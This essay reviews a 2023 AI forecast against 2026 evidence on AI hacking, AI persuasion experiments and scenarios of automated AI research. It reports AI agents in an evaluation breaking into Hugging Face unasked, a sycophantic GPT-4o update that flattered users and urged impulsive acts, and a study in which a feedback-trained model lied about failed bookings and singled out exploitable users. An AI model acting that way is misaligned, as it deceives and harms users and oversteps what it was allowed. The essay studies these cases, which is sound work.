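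As of July, attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered with AI, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Poireault also reports that a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them. The flaws that AI finds may be less dangerous than average, or defenders may be finding them first.

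Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, or about 22 unfixed reports for each fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the reports are probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without the ledger recording it, but a gap that large suggests that models can find flaws much faster than maintainers can deal with them.

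Attacks increased later than discoveries did. In September, security experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of fixes. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers run AI agents, often on cheap open models, with software originally designed for testing a company's own defences. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October.

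These agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC says they exploit no new kinds of weakness and give typical attackers no new abilities, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier. Steinhardt's reader made a similar point about the malware in 2023, saying that AI would mostly let attackers do familiar things to more people.

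AI agents have also attacked real systems without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR described the attack in an independent investigation the following month.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Several readers of the 2023 essay thought better AI would help defenders more than attackers. One argued that if a defender spends ten hours securing a system and an attacker spends 100 looking for flaws, the attacker may succeed. If the defender spends 1,000 hours on a system of similar size and the attacker spends 100,000, the attacker's chances are much worse, even though the attacker's advantage in hours has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. By then the defender has removed most of the flaws and can even prove mathematically that parts of the software are secure.

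Another reader argued that previous models would already have checked the software each new model examined, so GPT2030 would find little that they had missed unless AI progress was very sudden. A third compared hacking to piracy, which was a serious threat until navies brought it under control.

The main objection was that these arguments assume defenders can and will install the fixes. Many people run outdated software, and many companies have no process for updating the products they sell. This is especially common for routers and other devices with built-in software. Another commenter doubted that systems would stay a similar size, since modern programs depend on so much code from other suppliers.

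Some readers thought the outcome would depend on timing, because AI might first let unskilled people break into systems and only later become a routine part of checking software before release. One suggested that developers give defenders access to new models first, much as researchers warn a company about a flaw before publishing it.

The 2026 figures support the optimists on finding flaws. Defenders with access to good models have found huge numbers of them, often in old code. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the British government planned a four-week trial of AI for finding weaknesses in its own networks, then expanded it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of potential problems.

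The argument about hours works less well for fixing vulnerabilities, because it treats an hour of searching and an hour of repair as interchangeable. AI has made searching easy, but maintainers still have to review changes and users still have to install them. Anthropic's ledger shows the delay at the review stage.

Google's findings show a delay in installing fixes. The growth in exploitation in 2026 came mainly from flaws that software makers had already disclosed and patched, not from ones that only attackers knew about. Attackers are getting better at using AI to learn from patches, so more fixes protect users who update promptly but can put those who delay at greater risk. This also weakens the argument that new models will face software that earlier models have already checked, because attackers don't need the newest model to break into a system that is missing last year's updates.

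*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an explanation by Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, of why defenders find it harder to speed up this work with AI. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and little is lost if it fails. Defenders often have no such signal, and they have to change systems that people are using. A bad update can cut off a company's staff just as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. In Steinhardt's terms, models have the automatic measure of success they need for finding flaws, but not for much of the work of fixing them.

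The NCSC's annual report says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. The ability to replace an old system gives its owner an advantage that no attacker can match, but only if the owner is willing to pay for the replacement. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap" for many of the weaknesses that AI is now exposing.

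Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack comparable models. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking. The AI Security Institute later measured a smaller gap, though it warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps so quickly. Several months is long enough for Microsoft to fix a flaw and for a careful company to install the update, but it doesn't help protect routers that their manufacturers no longer support.

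The optimists have so far been right about well-maintained software, but their critics have been right about much of the rest. That could change if defenders' agents could safely act on their own. The British government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of agents meant to detect and block attacks, but Chismon says organisations can't yet rely on such systems.

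## Persuasion

Steinhardt's essay names manipulation, alongside hacking, as a way people could misuse GPT2030. If a million people talk with the model at once, it has a million hours (114 years) of conversation every hour. Steinhardt argued that if the model learned manipulation from those conversations, it could become far better at it than any person. Con artists get good at tricking people by practising on hundreds of victims, and GPT2030 could practise on vastly more. It might then sway users one at a time, or write news articles that sway the public.

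The argument is that models will become far better than people at manipulation by practising on their users. Such practice may not make them that good. Developers could also prevent it by not training on users' conversations, but models could still become persuasive in some other way.

### Models against people

When Steinhardt wrote the forecast, AI and people seemed about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The review found no difference between AI and people in how well they changed attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Studies of large language models have since given conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the conflict to differences in context.

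*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of a person agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information either, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been chance.

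In the study, the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal data is not statistically significant. The study first appeared to show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but the direct comparison contained a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in *Author Correction*.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid for persuading others. The 1,242 participants included quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, and persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose an assigned answer. Half the assigned answers were wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a person did. The gap was larger for wrong answers. Quiz takers working alone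 got 70% right, compared with 62% when a person argued for wrong answers and 55% when Claude did.

Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and quiz takers stayed confident of the right one, they followed its advice less often afterwards. Quiz takers did not become warier of human persuaders in the same way. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over people.

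The most demanding test is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In its first three experiments, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

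| Human persuaders | Experience | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
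| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours of practice and feedback | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' gap comes from a comparison within their own experiment, where the gap before coaching was 6.0 points. The best of the 275 individual laypeople and debaters scored four points below the AI average.

The conditions may have made people somewhat less persuasive, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A friend, a doctor, or a good speaker talking face to face might do much better.

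Some other comparisons are less informative. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that chatbots were more persuasive than a human advocate, but the chatbots held a conversation while the advocate appeared in a video of at most a minute, so the format could explain the difference.

### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

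The debaters wrote 34 words a minute. The forecast sets human speed at 380 words a minute, so a model running at only that speed would still write 11 times as fast as the debaters.

The extra speed lets a model make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude was persuasive because of its confident wording, but in the 2026 experiments AI used fewer words like "completely" than people did and was still more persuasive.

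An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested what makes one AI system more persuasive than another. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 models about 707 political positions. The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points.

| Change to the AI | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
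| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same, for companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Making models bigger is therefore an expensive way to make them more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reached a similar conclusion about written messages. Tailoring the argument also made little difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

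The changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the average shift to 15.9 points and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy did not seem to help either. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

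### From a survey answer to a vote

A ten-point shift can move someone from 35 to 45 on the scale, which still leaves them opposed to the policy. But among those who started out opposed, 48% supported the policy after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. None of these experiments measured votes, which also depend on the candidates, on other issues and on what the other side says before election day.

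Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable, which left AI ahead by only 1.5 points. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, though the repeated questions in Liu and colleagues' quiz made people more sceptical of AI.

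AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the final experiment of the study with debaters and canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21 pence more per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised seven pence more. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

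Across the models and strategies in the petition experiments, the effect on people's opinions did not predict the effect on whether they signed. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and gained signatures mainly from people who already did. A ranking of models by how far they shift survey answers would therefore be of little use to a campaign that wants its supporters to turn out.

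The participants were also paid to take part. Few voters would choose to discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, so getting their attention may be harder than persuading them. Campaigns paid for AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms, but that spending isn't evidence that the ads won votes. Ads also can't answer objections, as a chatbot can. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by about three points more. Campaigns reportedly also use AI to exchange text messages with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

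### Learning from users

The leading models' weights stay fixed while they talk with people, so they did not become persuasive by the route Steinhardt described. The closest test of his mechanism is the method in the 2025 study that used a second model to choose among draft replies. The second model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. Those conversations averaged nine minutes each, or about a year in total, and a million users talking at once would produce that much in 30 seconds.

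That year of practice added 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for companies' finished models. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no measurable gain. More data or a stronger training method might do better, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit. But they also knew each person's stated opinion before and after the conversation. A chatbot company can see whether users return or click a thumbs-up button, but usually not whether they changed their minds.

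Practice did little for the human persuaders either. The canvassers had the most experience but shifted opinions less than the debaters and about as much as the selected laypeople. The coached debaters could see how far each earlier conversation had moved the other person, but they improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance. These results don't fit the con-artist analogy well, although the canvassers' experience may not carry over well to typed arguments about policy.

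Models trained on users' approval have mainly learned to please users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with a person's views was one of the best predictors of which answer that person would prefer. Training on such preferences can therefore reward sycophancy, which is flattery and agreement at the expense of honesty.

OpenAI saw this happen in April 2025, after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for training GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and that OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing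 the update three days after finishing its release. It believes the ratings and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

A sycophantic model adopts the user's opinion instead of changing it, but training on user approval can also teach a model to manipulate users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to respond to failures of its booking tool by claiming that the booking had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded this. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

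This is the best evidence that Steinhardt's mechanism could work, although the users were simulated and the model was trained to win their approval rather than to spread an opinion. A company that rewarded a model for sales or donations would be training it much more directly to persuade.

In typed conversations, AI already changes strangers' stated opinions more than laypeople, professional canvassers and some of the world's best debaters do. Its effect is about one and a half times the debaters', a clear lead but not the huge gap Steinhardt described. The lead comes from writing speed rather than practice on users. Manipulation in his sense would mean getting people to act against their own interests, as a con artist does. The closest test with real people is Liu and colleagues' quiz, where Claude misled people more often than human persuaders did but failed more than half the time.

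## The datacenter full of AI researchers

AI research mainly needs code, ideas and chips, which a company that trains models already has. Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to run machine learning experiments by itself, plot the results and write them up, while graduate students and scientists chose the experiments and judged the results. He thought a student in 2030 might have the resources of a professor with several strong students.

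In a 2023 comment on the essay, Kokotajlo pointed out that earlier models would speed up research too, so GPT2030's abilities would arrive sooner. If models doubled the pace of research from the start of 2027, the three years of progress left until 2030 would take 18 months. Another reader expected a larger effect, because models could automatically test huge numbers of new designs, some inspired by the brain, and each success would make the next search easier.

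### The same multiplication, three years earlier

Three well-known scenarios have since built on this feedback, and all multiply speed, number of copies and skill much as Steinhardt did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. Its chapter "II. From AGI to Superintelligence" starts from the tens of millions of A100-equivalent chips that he expected a leading company to have in 2027. He used the price of GPT-4 Turbo to estimate that these chips would generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If people think at 100 tokens a minute, as he assumed, the chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments would leave the equivalent of about 100 million people.

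He then used Steinhardt's k² rule to trade copies for speed, starting from five times human speed, and arrived at a million copies at about 100 times. That number of copies looks too high, because they would do as much work as 100 million people, which would mean the extra speed did not reduce the total work. Under the rule, making each copy 20 times faster should cut the total work by a factor of about 4.5, which leaves roughly 220,000 copies.

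Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the idea its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could come as early as 2026.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of the three, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person. By September it has 300,000 copies of a model that is better than any person at AI research as a whole.

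| Scenario | Date | Copies | Speed of each copy, relative to a person | People thinking nonstop, at Steinhardt's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2030 | 1.8 million | 5 times | 9 million |
| Steinhardt, fast version | 2030 | 14,400 | 125 times | 1.8 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | 1 million | 100 times | 20 million |
| Amodei | About 2027 | Millions | 10 to 100 times | No rate given |
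| *AI 2027* | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 times | 9.5 million |
| *AI 2027* | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 times | 24 million |

The last column is needed because the scenarios define human speed differently. Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute is a fifth of Steinhardt's rate, while *AI 2027* uses ten words a second, about 1.6 times Steinhardt's. In common units, the later totals are between one and three times Steinhardt's main figure. The scenarios differ more widely on the date and on how good the models are at research.

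*AI 2027* gives an earlier date partly because it projects faster growth in computing power. In the scenario, OpenBrain is building datacenters in late 2025 that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOPs, the figure Steinhardt projected for 2030. The largest real training runs had probably only just passed 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025.

The projections for copies and speed have already come true. By late 2025, OpenAI's models were writing as many tokens as 26 million people, more than any row of the table, although most of those tokens went to customers. AI research did not explode, so the third factor, skill, matters most, along with how much progress skilled labour can make with a limited number of chips.

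### Why a million researchers give less than a million times the progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments. If the thinking and coding become 100 times faster, they take half a day instead of 50 days, but the experiments still take 50. The project now takes 50.5 days, so it is 1.98 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

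In general, if experiments take up a share s of the time and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. For a gain of 50, which *AI 2027* reaches in September 2027, experiments could take up no more than 2% of the original time. Otherwise the researchers would have to learn much more from each experiment or need far fewer of them.

Adding copies does not remove this limit. Many experiments need chips, and a million researchers sharing the chips that once served a thousand would each get a thousandth as much computing time. Some experiments also have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. Amodei compares this to an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes. He proposes asking, for any task, what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much being smarter helps when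 other things are scarce. He thinks the returns are high for the most important discoveries in biology, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

All three scenarios allow for such limits. Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold. In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 coders of March 2027 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, but they make algorithmic progress only four times faster. By June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run copies and 25% for their experiments.

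*AI 2027* calls this speed-up the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 10 means that a month of research with AI achieves what ten months would have achieved without it, counting the time experiments take. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the scenario treats as half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from buying more chips, which happens no faster than before, so overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast, the average of 10 and 1.

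A large multiplier also uses up the available discoveries sooner. If the cost of training a given model normally halves every year, a multiplier of 100 makes it halve every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings are possible before researchers reach hard limits, progress stops after 18 to 37 days.

### How far labour can replace chips

Economists study this kind of problem with production functions, which are formulas for how much a given mix of inputs produces. A standard one, applied to research, is

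progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments, both relative to their present levels. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. It is usually converted to the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows what a million times the labour achieves with the same number of chips. The equal weights are an assumption to keep the example simple.

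| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from a million times the labour | Most that labour alone could ever achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.77 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

The last row repeats the 100-day project. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.77. An elasticity of 0.5 would reduce this intelligence explosion to a doubling, and an elasticity of 1 would multiply the tenfold speed-up by a hundred. Past data can hardly determine the elasticity this precisely, because AI companies have added staff and chips at the same time, and nobody has observed a lab with a million times the researchers and no extra chips.

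Situational Awareness gives several reasons to expect at least a tenfold gain. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and Google trained the original transformer on eight chips in a few days. Efficiency improvements let the same chips run more experiments. Aschenbrenner's colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Good intuition would save more. An intern at one lab told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because the results were predictable.

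Aschenbrenner says the best counterargument he had heard came from James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, compared with perhaps a thousand people in the labs who work on frontier algorithms, yet the labs make most of the progress. Bradbury argues that this is because academics lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that few academics were working on large language models, and that those who did lacked the labs' accumulated knowledge. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, but was not far ahead.

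Neither comparison isolates the effect of chips, but Bradbury's is a serious problem for anyone who expects labour alone to produce an explosion. Aschenbrenner's strongest point is the saving from fewer mistakes, since it doesn't require the models to have new ideas, but a lab can make that saving only once.

A second economic question is whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down as ideas get harder to find. In Aschenbrenner's rough calculation, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. Once models do the research, a 100-fold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run 100 times as many researchers. If sustaining the pace takes only ten times as many, the next 100-fold gain should come about ten times sooner. If it took 1,000 times as many, the next gain would come later and progress would slow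 down. Aschenbrenner reports that Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman reached similar conclusions with growth models, as did Epoch AI.

This calculation attributes all the progress to researchers. Training computation grew about 3.6-fold a year, or nearly 170-fold in four years, and some of the increase presumably went to experiments. If the extra chips were responsible for much of the improvement in algorithms, the returns to labour are lower than this calculation suggests.

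Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labour available from AI is growing more than twentyfold a year. It argues that AI could still overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technology at half that rate. But if AI labour grows twentyfold a year and computing power for experiments grows only 3.6-fold, the computing power available for each unit of labour falls by more than 80% a year. The faster AI labour grows, the sooner progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research.

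### How much faster research has become

Both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predicted how the speed-up would grow. Aschenbrenner's column below shows a slower case, in which the last parts of a researcher's job take a few extra years to automate.

| Period | *AI 2027* | Aschenbrenner, slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2 times (2026–27) |
| January 2027 | 3 times | |
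| March 2027 | 4 times | |
| June 2027 | 10 times | 3 times or more (2027–28) |
| September 2027 | 50 times | |
| 2028–29 | | 10 times or more |

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before fits both predictions for the end of 2026. The quantities differ slightly, since METR looked at the models and not only at algorithms, and the low end of its range is almost no speed-up. A match at this stage is also weak evidence about the steep part of the curve, because faster coding alone could produce a doubling but not a 50-fold gain.

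The labs' own figures for coding are higher. By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times to four times in the seven months to April. Staff probably overestimate, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. But even if coding were four times as fast, the effect on research would be modest. If coding had made up half of research time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.6 times as fast.

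The trend in these surveys may be more reliable than the level, provided that staff exaggerate by about the same amount each time. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo used the trend to estimate when AI would fully automate programming. He estimated that AI made coding twice as fast and that the speed-up's excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and he guessed that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date would be spring 2028. The surveys alone imply a doubling time of about two months, or about 3.5 months after a correction for Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be autumn 2027.

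### Research judgment

When chips are scarce, choosing the right experiments matters more than coding them quickly. AI researchers call this ability research taste, which includes deciding what to study next and sensing which new approaches might work. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that the best researcher's taste makes the same experiments about four times as productive as the median researcher's. Taste is also hard to train, because it can take months to learn whether a research direction is good. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's human researchers stop coding by June 2027 but still contribute their judgment, and research would slow by half without them.

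Models already do well at research whose results are easy to score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The conditions suited automation because each failure had a measure, experiments on small models take little compute, and someone had already decided which failures were worth working on.

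*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that decision by asking models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, however, Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at research taste on tasks whose outcomes can be verified. The two findings are compatible if models are better at predicting which experiment will raise a score than at judging which questions are worth answering. METR's staff saw a similar weakness in the evaluations that models had designed for them, and rejected every one.

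Expert agreement is an imperfect standard, because experts can be wrong about which proposals will succeed. Still, the evidence fits Steinhardt's division of labour quite well. Models write and run experiments, while people choose which experiments to run and judge the results. The main difference is that this arrangement arrived about four years earlier than he expected.

If labour becomes abundant but judgment stays scarce, a lab will probably make very fast progress on anything it can measure. That could speed up AI research a great deal, since benchmark scores and training efficiency are both measurable. It would help less with problems where the main difficulty is choosing what to measure, as in much of AI safety.

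### How the scenarios have done so far

The year in *AI 2027*'s title was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing in 2024, according to co-author Eli Lifland in AXRP's *50* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but changing the scenario's dates would have meant rewriting much of it. The authors still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years, though it was not their central estimate.

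A story made of the most likely next steps also tends to leave out surprises. An event with a 3% chance of happening each month has about a 50% chance of happening within two years, but it is never the most likely event for the next month. Lifland thinks the scenario probably should have included more such events. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), readers raised a related problem with the scenario's timing. A step can take much longer than expected but can't take less than zero time, so adding up the most likely time for each step usually gives a date that is too early.

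That post found that two benchmark predictions for August 2025 had nearly come true by the end of September, and called this a delay of weeks. Commenters replied that the predictions dated from April, so a month's delay meant progress was 25% to 33% slower than predicted. They thought the coding benchmark was further behind than that.

The 65% figure, which comes from a self-assessment in early 2026, depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The largest training run, however, was behind schedule. The AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

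Some of the other results were:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annual revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months among US companies |

The first miss matters less than it seems to, because flaws in SWE-bench Verified mean that a model can score only about 84% without having memorised answers, which is just below the prediction. The estimated speed-up of AI research was further behind, mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated it at the start.

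At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year of explosive progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. By mid-2026, the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90% of what the scenario predicted.

Their forecasts became later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two co-wrote the same scenario, and the two-year gap between their medians suggests how uncertain these dates are.

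*Situational Awareness* has a mixed record too. A scorecard published two years after the essay rated three of its eight main predictions as on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, growth in effective computing power, and a huge rise in datacenter spending. It rated as wrong Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models would fade as the leading labs kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best open models were three to six months behind. The other four predictions were still undecided, including that AI would be able to do a researcher's job by 2027. In an earlier review, revenue was the clearest miss, at $60 billion a year against a predicted $100 billion by mid-2026, but that review was written in March, before the deadline. Claude did much of the research for both reviews, which makes them small examples of the division of labour Steinhardt expected.

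Amodei has kept to his dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though possibly much further, and imagined a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers that AI fitting his description could automate AI research completely or almost completely. Automating research to that degree is much harder than writing 90% of a company's code. It requires models that can decide for themselves which experiments to run with limited chips, and the best model did only slightly better than chance on the TASTE test.
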